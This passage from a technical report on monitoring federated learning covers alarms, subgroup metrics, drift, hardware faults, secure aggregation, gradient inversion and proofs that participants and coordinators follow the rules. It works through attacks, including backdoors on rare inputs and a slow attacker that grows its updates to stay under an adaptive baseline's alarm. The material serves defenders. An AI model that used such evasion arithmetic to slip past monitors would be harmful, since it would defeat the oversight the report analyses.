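GovTech Singapore's guidance spreads the signals listed earlier across five dashboards: operations, security, training, privacy and cost. The operations dashboard also shows failed runs and the last successful run. The training dashboard adds figures for each participant and a curve showing whether the model is still improving.

The guidance also defines eight alarms. The table pairs each one with an attack and an innocent cause that could set it off. These causes are illustrations and not part of the guidance.

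| Alarm | Possible attack | Possible fault or oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator doesn't respond | Someone floods it with traffic or shuts it down | Crash or network failure |
| System accepts a participant without a valid certificate, or the test for this fails | An intruder has disabled the check to admit another machine | Wrong setting after an update |
| Certificate expires soon, for example within 30 days | Someone blocks the renewal to force a participant out | Staff forgot to renew it |
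| List of revoked certificates is out of date | Someone blocks the new list so that a stolen certificate keeps working | The job that distributes the list failed |
| Secure aggregation fails too often | Participants drop out on purpose to stall training | Poor connections or short time limits |
| Run has used up its differential privacy allowance | An insider runs extra jobs to learn about individuals | More rounds than planned |
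| Participant reports that its data don't match the expected format or manifest | Someone has altered the files | New equipment saves files differently |
| Audit logs arrive late | An intruder is holding them back | Full disk or slow network |

Only for the certificate check does the guidance tell staff to suspect a security failure until they have verified the situation by hand.

None of the eight alarms responds to accuracy, loss or the content of an update. Participant C in the earlier example had a valid certificate and stayed connected, so its update of −1.20 would not have set off any of them. An operator might notice the update on the training dashboard, but only by looking at the right chart at the right time. Under the guidance, falling performance is a reason to investigate once a model is in use. It would be sensible to add an alarm for this during training, with a threshold that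 depends on how much performance varies when nothing is wrong.

### Daily cycles

Dropout and participation rates can vary with the time of day. In Google's 2019 figures, an average of 6 to 10 per cent of phones dropped out of a round. Bonawitz and colleagues found that the dropout rate was higher by day, when people use their phones. In a mainly American group of phones, the number taking part varied fourfold over 24 hours.

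Suppose 10,000 phones are available at three in the morning and 2,500 at three in the afternoon. To avoid a false alarm every afternoon, the operator sets the alarm to trigger below 2,000. If a fault then cuts the night-time number by 70 per cent, to 3,000, the alarm does not trigger. Comparing each hour with the same hour on earlier days would reveal the loss immediately. Google used automatic monitors that raised alerts when a measurement departed substantially from its pattern over time.

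The cycle also affects an attacker's influence. An attacker with 50 phones that always appear idle and charging controls 0.5 per cent of the available phones at night and 2 per cent in the afternoon. A round of 300 phones chosen at random therefore includes, on average, 1.5 of the attacker's phones at night and 6 in the afternoon.

Bonawitz and colleagues also note that a phone's availability is related to the data on it, for example through its time zone. Phones around the world would supply text from different countries at different hours, so the loss could rise and fall every day without an attack or a fault.

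### What averages hide

Suppose a model is 90 per cent accurate on 10,000 test cases, then starts failing on all 50 cases from one small group of patients. It loses 45 correct answers, so overall accuracy falls by 0.45 percentage points, to 89.55 per cent. If each round uses a new sample of test cases, chance alone would typically move accuracy by √(0.9 × 0.1 / 10,000), or 0.3 points, so this drop would not stand out. Reusing the same cases removes the sampling variation, but accuracy still moves a little from round to round as the model changes.

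The same failure is much easier to see in a smaller group of test cases that contains all 50:

| Cases on the chart | Number | Accuracy after the failure | Typical chance variation | Drop divided by variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10,000 | 89.55% | 0.3 points | 1.5 |
| One class of ten | 1,000 | 85.5% | 0.9 points | 4.7 |
| One hospital of twenty | 500 | 81% | 1.3 points | 6.7 |
| The affected patients | 50 | 0% | 4.2 points | 21 |

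A problem that shows up in one breakdown of the results can be hidden in another. If the 50 cases are spread evenly over ten classes, accuracy in each class falls by only 0.45 points. If they are also spread over twenty hospitals, no hospital's chart changes much either. A panel therefore needs results by class, by participant and by subgroups such as age or type of scanner. For each class, it should also show which wrong answers the model gives, because an attacker who wants tumours classified as harmless will increase one particular kind of error, and accuracy combines all errors into one figure.

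More charts also mean more false alarms. If an operator follows 100 subgroups and investigates every change larger than twice the typical variation, about five will cross that threshold by chance in each round. Requiring a change to persist for several rounds would remove most of these false alarms. Charts also cover only the groups someone thought to define, and these rarely include images with a backdoor's trigger.

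Averaging over participants causes similar problems. Google's system saved each round's metrics as summaries of the phones' reports, such as the mean. If 294 phones report a loss of 0.40 and six report 2.40, the mean rises only to 0.44 and the median doesn't move, but the 99th percentile jumps to 2.40. Storing a few extreme percentiles would show that something was wrong, though not on which phones.

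### Tools for examining participants

In *VADAF*, Meng, Wei and colleagues (2021) built a more detailed display for finding abnormal participants. It combines charts of loss and accuracy with a map that places each participant by how far its model is from the average. They simulated 3,383 participants, each with one person's handwritten digits, and selected 100 per round.

Some participants trained honestly, then reversed their updates or added random noise, so their loss and accuracy looked normal. The map exposed every participant who reversed an update or added noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 or more. It missed noise of 0.001 or less, which did no obvious damage. In a second experiment, which used photographs, the tool generally found backdoors and random labels once training had converged, but it missed participants who relabelled a single class, such as one who labelled every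 aeroplane a bird.

VADAF also flagged honest participants whose digits were skewed or incomplete. Their models performed clearly better than the attackers' models, which was a useful clue, but the researchers confirmed the cause by opening the training images, which a coordinator in a real system can't do. A professor and two doctoral students tried the tool and found it useful, though one pointed out that displaying a single participant's history would conflict with privacy requirements in practice. The interviews did not measure how often these experts reached the right diagnosis.

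The newest of these tools, *FACDVis* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), did have such a test, in which six people examined a run that contained attacks. All six identified the same seven abnormal training participants and the same four rounds. Only two named all four attacks: free-riding, a backdoor, noisy data and swapped labels. Three recognised only the free-riding, and one recognised the free-riding and the backdoor.

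So the users could tell who had behaved abnormally and when, but most could not tell what those participants had done. An operator's task is harder still, because the cause could also be a broken machine or a new group of patients. In a separate experiment, 80 of 100 participants were abnormal, and the method recognised 94 per cent of them on average across five kinds of attack. Comparisons between participants usually depend on an honest majority, which this experiment lacked.

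Two other tools address diagnosis more broadly. *Inspecting the Running Process of Horizontal Federated Learning via Visual Analytics* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2021) presents HFLens, which compares participants within and across rounds and ranks their contributions. The evidence for it is two case studies and feedback from experts. *FedCare* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool designed specifically to distinguish malicious failures from innocent ones, which the researchers argue are more common and have received less attention. The tool helps the operator judge which kind has occurred and recommends a defence. According to a press release (AlphaGalileo, *FedCare*), training converged faster and accuracy improved in both case studies when operators used the tool. Better accuracy doesn't establish that the diagnosis was correct, because removing an honest participant with poor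 data can also raise accuracy.

Some displays are better suited to learning what attacks look like. *Visualizing the Shadows* (2024) plots updates in three dimensions and shows users in advance which participants are malicious. *Federated Behavioural Planes* (2024) tracks participants on two charts, one for their models' errors and one for how the models reach decisions. The second chart could separate two participants whose models have the same error rate for different reasons.

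#### The view from inside a hospital

A participant such as a hospital can examine its own records, which the coordinator cannot see. *HetVis* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool to help participants do this. The participant trains a separate model on only its own data and compares that model's answers with the shared model's. Where the two disagree, the participant's data probably differ from everyone else's. The tool groups these cases so that a person can look for what they have in common.

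In one case study, two participants trained a model to recognise whether people in photographs wore face masks. After 90 rounds, the two models gave different results for 547 of one participant's images. Some showed masks with unusual patterns, which the shared model failed to recognise. Others showed a person holding a banana over their mouth, which someone had wrongly labelled as a mask.

By round 200 there were 347 disagreements, and the shared model recognised most of the patterned masks. But it had also begun to classify a banana as a mask. An operator who sees only that the number of disagreements is falling therefore can't tell whether the shared model has learned from unusual but correct data or from false labels.

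Wang and colleagues interviewed three researchers for about an hour each. All three said the tool helped them form better hypotheses about differences in data than their usual methods did. The case studies included no attacks, so they don't show whether a hospital could use the tool to recognise one.

### Kinds of drift

Drift is a change over time in participants' data, or in the relation between inputs and correct answers. If x is an input, such as a scan, and y is its correct label, there are three basic kinds:

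| Kind | What changes | Example | What a monitor might see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input drift | P(x), how often each kind of input occurs | A new scanner makes brighter images | Different image statistics, perhaps a higher loss |
| Label drift | P(y), how often each label occurs | More patients have pneumonia in winter | Different numbers of cases per class |
| Concept drift | P(y given x), the correct label for a given input | A new guideline reclassifies small nodules as harmless | Similar images, but a higher loss on nodules |

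Label drift can lower overall accuracy even if the model is as good as before. Suppose a model correctly classifies 95 per cent of healthy patients and 70 per cent of ill ones. If the share of ill patients rises from 10 to 30 per cent, overall accuracy falls from 92.5 to 87.5 per cent. The accuracy for each class stays the same, which is another reason to show results by class.

Concept drift is the hardest to tell apart from an attack. A hospital that follows the new guideline and an attacker who relabels small nodules as harmless could train on identical images with identical labels. They would then send the same update, so no analysis of the update could distinguish them. The operator has to find out whether the guideline exists and applies to those patients.

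Drift is easy to leave out of a monitoring system. *FedMon* lists data drift, skew and staleness among the things to measure, but the toolkit's default dataset measurements are size and loading time.

#### Drift that arrives at different times

Suppose five hospitals adopt the guideline in March and five in June. Between March and June, the same scan has two correct labels, so a shared model has to be wrong for one group. The early adopters will look abnormal at first because they are in the minority. Once more hospitals have switched, the late adopters will look abnormal even though they have changed nothing.

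*Federated Learning under Distributed Concept Drift* (Jothimurugesan, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) addresses this with FedDrift, a method that maintains several shared models. Each participant tests the existing models on its newest data. If even the best one has become worse by more than a set amount, the participant starts a new model. The system later merges models that do almost equally well on each other's data, so hospitals whose data changed in the same way end up sharing a model.

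FedDrift is designed to improve accuracy, not security. It might still limit an attack, because a participant with false labels could end up with a separate model. But it could also split off an honest hospital, which would then lose the benefit of the others' data. In either case, a new group on the dashboard would show that a participant's data had changed, but not why.

### Hardware and software faults

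A processor can also return a wrong number without reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. Computers store each parameter as a row of bits, and the effect of an error depends on which bit changes. For a value of 0.15 in the common 32-bit format, changing the last bit shifts it by about 0.000000015. Changing the sign bit gives −0.15, and changing the highest bit of the exponent gives roughly 5 followed by 37 zeros. A monitor will easily detect the enormous value but almost certainly miss the tiny change.

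In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025), Ma, Pei and colleagues compared the calculations of healthy machines with those of machines that a cloud provider had removed from service because of silent data corruption. Most errors changed the gradients only slightly, but they could still lead the model to different final parameters, and some caused sudden jumps in the loss. An operator could easily mistake such a jump for an attack.

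Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on about 16,000 processors, and attributes six of them to silent data corruption. That is one case per 147,000 processor-days. At the same rate, ten hospitals with eight processors each would have one case between them about every five years. The true rate is probably higher because Meta counted only the cases it noticed, and a defective processor may make many errors. Still, an operator with 80 processors should not suspect silent corruption first when an update looks odd.

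Software faults are a more likely cause of unusual readings. In *Where is the Testbed for my Federated Learning Research?*, Božič, Faustino and colleagues (2024) ran popular training methods on 28 small computers and 20 Android phones, with a dashboard showing live measurements. They found bugs and inefficiencies that nobody had reported before. Researchers usually test such methods in simulation on a single server, where differences between real devices don't appear.

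### A hospital buys a new scanner

Suppose ten hospitals train a model together to find tumours. Hospital H's updates normally have a length of about 0.50 and a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the average of the other hospitals' updates. In round 60, the length rises to 0.90 and the similarity falls to 0.3. When the coordinator's staff call, H explains that it started using a new scanner the week before.

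The explanation is plausible, but the staff can compare it with five kinds of observation:

| Observation | Favours drift | Favours a fault | Favours an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onset | Change grows with the new scanner's share of the images | Change follows a software update, or comes and goes | Change has no known cause |
| Direction | Steady, and similar at other hospitals with this scanner | Erratic, or limited to one part of the model | Steady, towards one particular wrong answer |
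| Persistence | Fades as the shared model learns the new images | Ends when staff replace a machine or program | Continues, or returns in selected rounds |
| Local records | Image files name the new scanner, with matching dates | Error messages or failed hardware tests | Records are missing or contradict each other |
| Other hospitals' test data | Little change | Worse in many classes | Worse in one class |

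#### Onset and direction

A sudden start doesn't by itself suggest malice. In the experiment by Bhaskar and colleagues, the malicious participant's reported loss was stable until the manipulation began and then changed abruptly, but a new scanner can also cause an abrupt change on the day it goes into service.

The staff need to know which data H trains on before they can interpret the timing. If H has 5,000 old scans and adds 100 new ones per round, the new scanner accounts for 2 per cent of the images after one round and 17 per cent after ten. The update should then change gradually, so the scanner would not explain a full-sized jump in round 60. If H trains only on the latest week's scans, however, the staff should expect the jump. An attacker who knows about the scanner could also time the attack for the day it goes into service.

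A steady direction rules out many random faults, but both drift and a deliberate attack can produce one. If another hospital's updates moved in a similar way when it installed the same scanner, H's explanation becomes more credible. If they did not, the two hospitals may simply have different settings or patients.

#### Persistence and local records

If the scanner is the cause, H's updates should move closer to the others' as the shared model learns to handle the new images. This convergence is weak evidence of honesty because the model can also learn false labels, as in the banana example, until the participant who supplied them no longer stands out. A fault that disappears after a repair is easier to interpret, although an attacker may also stop when staff begin asking questions.

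Scanners usually record their manufacturer and model in the image files, so H can check whether the new images account for the change. The hash of H's data manifest should also have changed, and a format alarm at the same time would also be consistent with a new scanner. These records could confirm that the scanner exists and that its images are in the dataset, but not that H computed its update from them.

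*Extending FAIR Principles with Observability for Trustworthy Federated Learning* (2026) describes a prototype in which two participants exchange evidence about their datasets without sharing the data. Operators can change the weight of each kind of evidence and see the effect on the participants' trust scores. Such a system would make H's records easier to check. But the datasets in the prototype were synthetic, and a dishonest hospital could supply false evidence. Operators should log any change to these weights, because an insider could alter them to raise a participant's score.

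#### Tests on other hospitals' data

The coordinator can add H's update to the model and have the other nine hospitals test the result. Suppose accuracy rises from 70 to 78 per cent on H's new scans and falls from 90 to 89.8 per cent elsewhere. Drift could explain this large gain and small loss, but so could an attack that adds a backdoor to otherwise honest training.

An honest update can do more harm than this. If the new scanner produces much brighter images, training on them may temporarily make the model worse on everyone else's images. The staff should therefore check which types of error have increased. A small drop in accuracy in every class is compatible with a change in brightness, while a rise only in missed tumours would be a reason to check H's labels more closely.

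#### Changing one thing at a time

The hospital can narrow down the cause by repeating its training with different data and a different machine, always starting from the same shared model:

| | Usual machine | Another machine |
|---|---|---|
| Old scans only | If the update is still abnormal, the new scans are not the cause | If it is normal only here, suspect the usual machine |
| New scans included | The abnormal update from round 60 | If it is still abnormal, the usual machine is not the cause |

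If both machines produce an abnormal update, but only with the new scans, the cause lies in the new data. A radiologist from another hospital could then relabel a sample of 50 new scans. If 48 labels match, widespread mislabelling is unlikely. If 20 tumours are labelled "harmless", the labels are seriously wrong, but the cause may be a mistake in the software that transfers labels from the scanner rather than an attack.

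This procedure works well if the hospital is honest and wants to find a fault, but much less well if it is dishonest, because H's staff choose the scans, run the programs and report the results. They can do everything correctly during the test and resume sending altered updates the next day.

### Baselines that adapt

Even after the staff accept the explanation, the monitor would keep flagging the hospital if it still used H's old baseline. A common remedy is a baseline that follows recent measurements, like SENTINEL's running average, where β again sets how slowly the baseline changes.

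Suppose the monitor flags an update when its length differs from the previous baseline by more than 0.20. After H's length jumps from 0.50 to 0.90, the difference starts at 0.40 and is multiplied by β each round. With β = 0.9, the flags stop after seven rounds.

An attacker can exploit the same adjustment by lengthening its updates gradually. If it adds a fixed amount *a* each round, the gap between the update and the baseline approaches *a* / (1 − β) and never exceeds it. The attacker therefore avoids the alarm as long as *a* is no larger than 0.20 × (1 − β). With β = 0.9, it can add 0.02 per round and go from 0.50 to 1.20 in 35 rounds without being flagged. Sending an update of length 1.20 in the first round would have set off the alarm.

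| β | Rounds in which an honest jump to 0.90 triggers a flag | Rounds an attacker needs to reach 1.20 unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 | 35 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 350 |

Slower adaptation means ten times as much work for the attacker, but also about ten times as many false alarms for the honest hospital. Leaving flagged measurements out of the baseline prevents a sudden attack from shifting it, but also prevents the baseline from ever reaching H's new level. It doesn't stop the slow attacker, whose updates are never flagged.

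Some systems adapt only when many participants change together. SENTINEL, for example, clears a stage's flags when most machines in that stage exceed the limits at once. This makes sense when a change in the training data or learning rate affects everyone. It doesn't help hospital H, which changed alone. Attackers who control a majority of a stage could also use the rule to clear their own flags.

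Methods that adjust training in response to drift carry a similar risk. In *Flash*, also from 2023, Panchal, Choudhary and colleagues treat large updates as a sign of concept drift and adjust the learning rate so that the shared model adapts faster. If an attacker caused the large updates, this adjustment might increase the attack's effect.

Keeping a fixed baseline alongside the adaptive one is more robust. The adaptive baseline catches sudden changes, and the fixed one limits the total change since a person last reviewed the participant. With a total limit of 0.40, the slow attacker with β = 0.9 would trigger a review after about 20 rounds, at a length of 0.90. H would also trigger one if its updates grew any longer, and the staff would have to decide again whether the scanner explained the increase. If they accepted a false explanation and reset the fixed baseline, the attacker could start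 another slow increase.

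## Monitoring when updates must stay private

Most of the checks on hospital H's updates required the coordinator to see the updates. H might reasonably refuse to share them, because an update can reveal the data used to compute it. Participants can use cryptography to hide their updates, but this also hides any updates sent by an attacker.

### What an update reveals

The leak is easiest to see in a model whose first layer is fully connected, meaning that each of its units, or neurons, receives every input value. A typical neuron multiplies the inputs by its weights, adds a number called the bias, and passes the result on only if it is positive. If just one example in a batch activates the neuron, training produces these gradients:

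gradient of the weights = c · x

gradient of the bias = c

where x is the example and c measures how strongly the neuron affects the loss. Dividing one by the other gives x. Suppose a patient's record consists of the values 0.2 and 0.9, and c is 0.5. The hospital sends 0.10 and 0.45 for the weights and 0.5 for the bias, and the coordinator recovers the record exactly.

Usually several examples activate the same neuron, and their contributions to its gradient add up. *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) describes an attack that separates them step by step. Once the coordinator has recovered one example, it computes that example's share of every other neuron's gradient and subtracts it. Some neurons then have only one example left, which the coordinator can recover in turn. Without altering the model, the attack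 recovered 94 to 100 per cent of the photographs in batches of up to 128, along with their labels.

The attack requires a fully connected first layer and an update from a single training step. Most image models start with a different kind of layer, and federated averaging uses many steps. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Valadi, Beerens and colleagues, 2025) tested a more general attack, which adjusts a guessed image until it would produce the observed update. It found the attack unlikely to work on modern image models if the coordinator follows the rules, even when the batch is a single image. One of three object detectors leaked, and only when participants trained it in the mode meant for making predictions. The study excluded attackers who already have a good model of what the private images look like.

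These results may not apply to other kinds of data. Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish project in which two healthcare providers trained a model to predict readmission after heart failure. The privacy regulator concluded that the model weights might expose patients' information, and the project was not extended, although the regulator has since become more favourable to the technique. That model used tables of patient data, and Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi recovered a complete batch of 64 tabular records in separate work. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) also lists research on recovering text from language models' gradients.

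### Masks that cancel

To reveal only the sum of the updates, secure aggregation has each pair of participants agree on a secret random number. One of the pair adds it to their update and the other subtracts it, so that it disappears from the sum. With participants in a fixed order, participant i's total mask is

maskᵢ = (sum of sᵢⱼ for all j after i) − (sum of sᵢⱼ for all j before i)

where sᵢⱼ is the number that i and j share. The arithmetic wraps around at a fixed limit, like a clock, so that a masked value gives no hint of the original.

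In hundredths, the updates from the first example are +20, +10 and −120. The arithmetic wraps around at 1,000. A and B share the number 417, A and C share 268, and B and C share 893.

| Participant | Update | Calculation | Value sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 20 + 417 + 268 | 705 |
| B | 10 | 10 − 417 + 893 | 486 |
| C | −120 | −120 − 268 − 893 = −1,281, then add 2,000 | 719 |

The values sent add up to 1,910, which wraps around to 910. Numbers above 500 stand for negative ones, so the sum is 910 − 1,000 = −90, or −0.90. The coordinator divides by three and gets −0.30, the same average as before. But it can't infer C's update from the 719 alone, because for every possible update some mask would produce 719. The coordinator can work out C's update only if A and B both help it.

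If C disconnects after A and B have added their masks, the masks they share with C stay in the sum. The protocol therefore spreads backup pieces of each participant's secrets among the others, who can help the coordinator remove the leftover masks.

*RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021) points out that the original protocol protects privacy but not the correctness of the sum. If C subtracts the wrong mask, the coordinator gets a meaningless total and can't tell who caused it.

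### What the coordinator can still measure

| Measurement | With secure aggregation |
|---|---|
| Length and direction of one participant's update | Lost |
| Change in loss from one participant's update | Lost |
| Comparison with the participant's earlier updates | Lost |
| Identity, certificate and software version | Available |
| Dropouts and arrival times | Available |
| Loss and number of examples that participants report | Available, and as easy to falsify as before |
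| Sum of all updates | Available |
| Accuracy of the combined model, including by class | Available |

The sum can still show that something is wrong, but less clearly as more participants join. Suppose honest updates to one parameter average +0.15 with a standard deviation of 0.05. C's update of −1.20 is then 27 standard deviations from the mean. In an average over 100 participants, C shifts the result by 1.35 / 100 = 0.0135, while the normal standard deviation of that average is 0.05 / √100 = 0.005, so the shift is only 2.7 standard deviations. In general, averaging over n participants divides an outlier's distance from the mean, measured in standard deviations, by √n.

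Identifying C is harder still, for reasons that a better detector can't overcome:

1. To blame C for a bad update, the coordinator needs evidence that depends on what C sent.
2. Secure aggregation withholds everything about the individual updates except their sum.
3. The sum doesn't depend on who sent which update. If A had sent −1.20 and C had sent +0.20, it would still be −0.90.

The sum of the updates from one round can't show whether A or C is the attacker. The coordinator could compare many rounds and notice that the bad sums occur only when C takes part. But this works because sums over changing groups reveal something about individuals. If A, B and C take part in one round and only A and B in the next, the difference between the sums gives a rough idea of C's update. *Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo, 2025) cites research in which a coordinator used sums from many rounds to infer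 participants' data.

Any way around the conflict has to weaken the second premise. The coordinator can learn one extra fact about each update, learn sums of updates from smaller groups of participants, or have a protected machine inspect what the coordinator can't see.

### Proving that a hidden update is small

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Lycklama and colleagues use such proofs in RoFL to enforce a limit on updates that the coordinator can't see. Each participant first sends a commitment to every value in its update, which hides the value from the coordinator and prevents the participant from changing it later. The participant then proves that the committed values obey the limit, which can apply to the largest value or to the length of the update as a vector. If a proof fails, the coordinator can tell which participant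 sent it.

With a limit of 0.50, C could still send −0.50 in every round, as it could with clipping, because the proof covers the update's size but not its direction.

In experiments by Lycklama and colleagues, an attacker who controlled one participant in a single round could plant a backdoor by multiplying its update by 30 or 100. A suitable limit on update size stopped this attack. It also stopped an attacker who took part in every round and targeted common inputs, such as ordinary sevens in a set of handwritten digits.

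The limit on update size failed against a persistent attacker who targeted rare inputs, such as sevens with a crossbar. Few honest participants have examples that would correct the error, so small updates are enough to plant the backdoor. It worked on half of the targeted images after 75 rounds for the digits and after 500 rounds for a set of photographs. The attack is therefore more practical for a hospital, which takes part that often, than for a phone, which almost never does.

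The coordinator also has to choose a limit on the length of updates without seeing them. Lycklama and colleagues set it at 1.5 times the median length that participants report. A few false reports hardly change the median, so participants don't have to prove that their reports are true. The researchers argue that the reports reveal very little.

#### What the proofs cost

In RoFL, a participant took about 5.5 seconds to prove that none of 8,192 parameters exceeded a limit, and the proof was about 1 megabyte. To save time, the coordinator can check a random sample of values, chosen only after it receives the commitments. If 1 per cent of the values break the limit, a check of 500 has a 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7 per cent, chance of missing them all. An attacker who changes only a few values would probably escape detection, and checking a sample isn't safe for limits on an update's overall length.

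Other systems differ in what participants can prove and in what happens when someone cheats. The table follows the comparison by Ma and colleagues, whose own system is Armadillo. An exchange is one trip from the coordinator to the participants and back.

| System | What participants prove | If someone cheats | Exchanges per training round |
|---|---|---|---|
| EIFFeL (2022) | Any rule the coordinator sets | The round continues without the cheater | 4 |
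| RoFL (2021) | Limit on length or largest value | The coordinator abandons the round | 6 |
| ACORN-detect (2023) | Same as RoFL | The coordinator abandons the round | 7 |
| ACORN-robust (2023) | Same as RoFL | The coordinator finds and removes the cheater | Usually 9 to 13 |
| Armadillo (2025) | Same as RoFL | The coordinator removes the cheater | 3 |

EIFFeL is the most flexible, but its participants check one another's proofs, and each participant's work grows with the square of the number of participants. Abandoning a round takes the coordinator little work, but it lets one cheater stop training by cheating in every round. Using fewer exchanges shortens a round because the coordinator has to wait for slow phones in each exchange. In simulations with 1,000 participants, a round took 37 to 55 seconds with Armadillo and at least 203 to 341 seconds with ACORN-robust.

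None of these figures applies to a large model. An Armadillo participant needs about 15 seconds of computing for 16,000 parameters. If this time grew in proportion to the number of parameters, it would be about 21 minutes per round for Google's keyboard model, which has 1.4 million parameters, and about 12 days for Covenant-72B's compressed updates. Ma and colleagues say that large language models are outside Armadillo's scope.

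Participants in Armadillo also have to trust the coordinator to follow the protocol, but they don't have to trust it not to snoop. RoFL and ACORN-detect are meant to protect privacy even from a coordinator that breaks the rules, but Ma and colleagues say nobody has formally proved this for the versions with limits. *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) describes a newer design that avoids a separate proof for each value. Participants also prove that their shared masks match, which exposes anyone who spoils the sum with a wrong mask.

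### Sums over small groups

The coordinator can instead divide participants into groups and run secure aggregation within each group. It then sees one sum per group and can apply ordinary detectors to the sums. In groups of five, C's update would stand out by 27 / √5, or about 12 spreads, compared with 2.7 among all 100 participants. Grouping requires no new cryptography and reduces the number of masks each participant needs.

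Discarding a flagged group of five that has one attacker also discards the work of four honest participants. If one participant in ten is malicious, 41 per cent of groups of five include at least one attacker, so discarding all of those groups would waste much of the honest work. If there is only one attacker, the coordinator can shuffle the groups each round and look for the participant whose groups are always flagged. An honest participant shares the attacker's group in only 4 per cent of rounds, so the attacker would soon stand out. But summing updates over different groups each round also gives the coordinator more chances to work out individual updates.

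Small groups also protect the data less than they seem to. If five hospitals each send a single-step gradient from 20 records, the sum is equivalent to a gradient from one batch of 100, which is within the range where Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi recovered almost everything from a vulnerable model. The coordinator could still read the records, though it would not know which hospital each came from. Participants must also trust the coordinator to form the groups fairly, because it could group H with four fake participants and subtract their updates from the sum to recover H's.

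### Scoring inside protected hardware

Some processors can run a program in a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of memory that the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to read. Before sending anything, participants ask for an attestation, a statement signed by the hardware that identifies the program by its hash. They then encrypt their updates so that only that program can decrypt them. The program computes the scores, leaves out suspicious updates and releases the average of the rest.

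This approach lets the program use every measurement from the earlier sections, including direction and loss, and usually takes far less computing time than zero-knowledge proofs. However, the designers have to restrict what the program releases. If the coordinator could see each participant's loss score on test data of its choice, it could use the scores to learn about a hospital's patients. Releasing only the names of flagged participants reveals much less, but leaves staff with little information to give a hospital that asks why the program flagged it.

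Participants have to trust the processor's manufacturer and the physical security of the machine. The coordinator usually owns the machine and is therefore well placed to attack it. TEE.fail, an attack published in October 2025, extracts secrets from Intel's and AMD's protected environments by tapping a server's memory connections with equipment costing less than $1,000. These environments therefore protect updates better from a curious engineer who connects remotely than from an owner willing to open the server.

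### What privacy noise does to detection

Even a sum can reveal something about one person, so some systems add random noise to provide differential privacy. The effect on monitoring depends on who adds the noise. Suppose each participant shrinks any update longer than 0.50 to that length, then adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.50 to every parameter. With a million parameters, the noise has a length of about 0.50 × √1,000,000 = 500, a thousand times the maximum length of an update.

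The cosine similarity of two honest updates would then fall from 0.8 to less than a millionth, well below the values of around 0.001 that chance alone produces. The coordinator couldn't distinguish an honest participant from an attacker, or from a free-rider that sends only noise. If 100 participants share the task of adding the noise, each adds a tenth as much, but each participant's noise is still 100 times as long as its update.

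If the coordinator sees the updates and adds the noise to their sum, it can score each update first, so the noise doesn't affect the scores. But then the participants have to trust the coordinator with their updates. With secure aggregation, it sees only the noisy sum. In the example with 100 participants, C's update, now limited to −0.50, would shift the average by 1.3 spreads without noise and 0.9 with it.

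Lycklama and colleagues expect noise to weaken backdoors on rare inputs, because it makes a model less able to memorise unusual examples. For the same reason, it can make the model worse for patients with rare conditions.

### Who monitors the coordinator

A dishonest coordinator can get around secure aggregation by sending one participant the real model and everyone else a model that produces updates of zero, so that the sum is that participant's update. Participants can detect this by comparing hashes of the models they received. In Armadillo, they would send the hashes to a committee of participants, which excludes anyone whose hash differs from the majority's.

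Comparing hashes doesn't help if the coordinator sends everyone the same harmful model, for example one with altered weights that make updates reveal more. Wang and Li (2025), in *Hear No Evil*, propose that participants test each model before training on it:

1. The participant trains the received model for 5 steps on 128 of its own examples.
2. After each step, it records statistics such as the mean, spread and largest value of the weights in the layers that known attacks alter. For some layers it records the outputs instead.
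3. It calculates z, the number of standard deviations between each new statistic and its average over the preceding steps.
4. If any z exceeds a set limit, it sends no update that round.

The test took 0.72 to 0.88 seconds on a powerful desktop computer. In an attack that altered a model's last layer, one z value reached almost 100 billion. In an unaltered model, the highest values stayed below 4,000 throughout training, so a limit between these values would have distinguished the two models.

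However, Wang and Li give detailed results for only this attack and report no false positive rate. They argue that subtler attacks are impractical because these depend on outdated model designs and single-step updates. The test also can't detect a coordinator that sends a model it hasn't tampered with and then tries to reconstruct data from the updates, as in the attack by Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, because nothing about the model is unusual.

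#### Proving that the coordinator followed the rules

A coordinator might also discard H's updates without justification, or publish an average that it never computed. Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning*, present a design from September 2026 that would expose this. Participants publish commitments to their updates on a public board where nobody can delete anything, and send the updates themselves to the coordinator. The coordinator then proves three things about the round:

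- It correctly computed each update's cosine similarity to the sum of all updates.
- It excluded exactly those updates whose similarity was below the published limit.
- It correctly averaged the rest.

Anyone can check the proofs without seeing the updates. The design makes the coordinator accountable for how it uses the updates, but the coordinator still sees them, so the conflict between privacy and detection remains.

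Lesaignoux and colleagues tested the detection rule on three datasets with six kinds of attack and 10 to 40 per cent malicious participants. Accuracy was on average 2.7 percentage points lower than in training without attacks. The drop was 1.8 points with the team's earlier method, which is impractical to prove, and 2.8 points with taking the median. On handwritten characters, the rule classified every participant correctly under five of the attacks, but only 81 per cent under the sixth when 40 per cent of participants were malicious. The tests didn't include backdoors.

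The team estimated the computing times for larger runs:

| Parameters | Participants | Time to produce the proofs | Time to check them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 | 108 seconds | 9 seconds |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 30 minutes | 14 minutes |

That may be acceptable for hospitals that train a small model over several weeks. But a valid proof shows only that the coordinator applied the rule, not that the rule was fair. A children's hospital whose updates always fall below the limit would be left out every time, even though each proof was valid. The published proofs also don't reveal who was excluded, partly so that attackers can't learn how to stay just above the limit, so the hospital would depend on the coordinator to tell it that it had been left out.

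#### Public logs and attested servers

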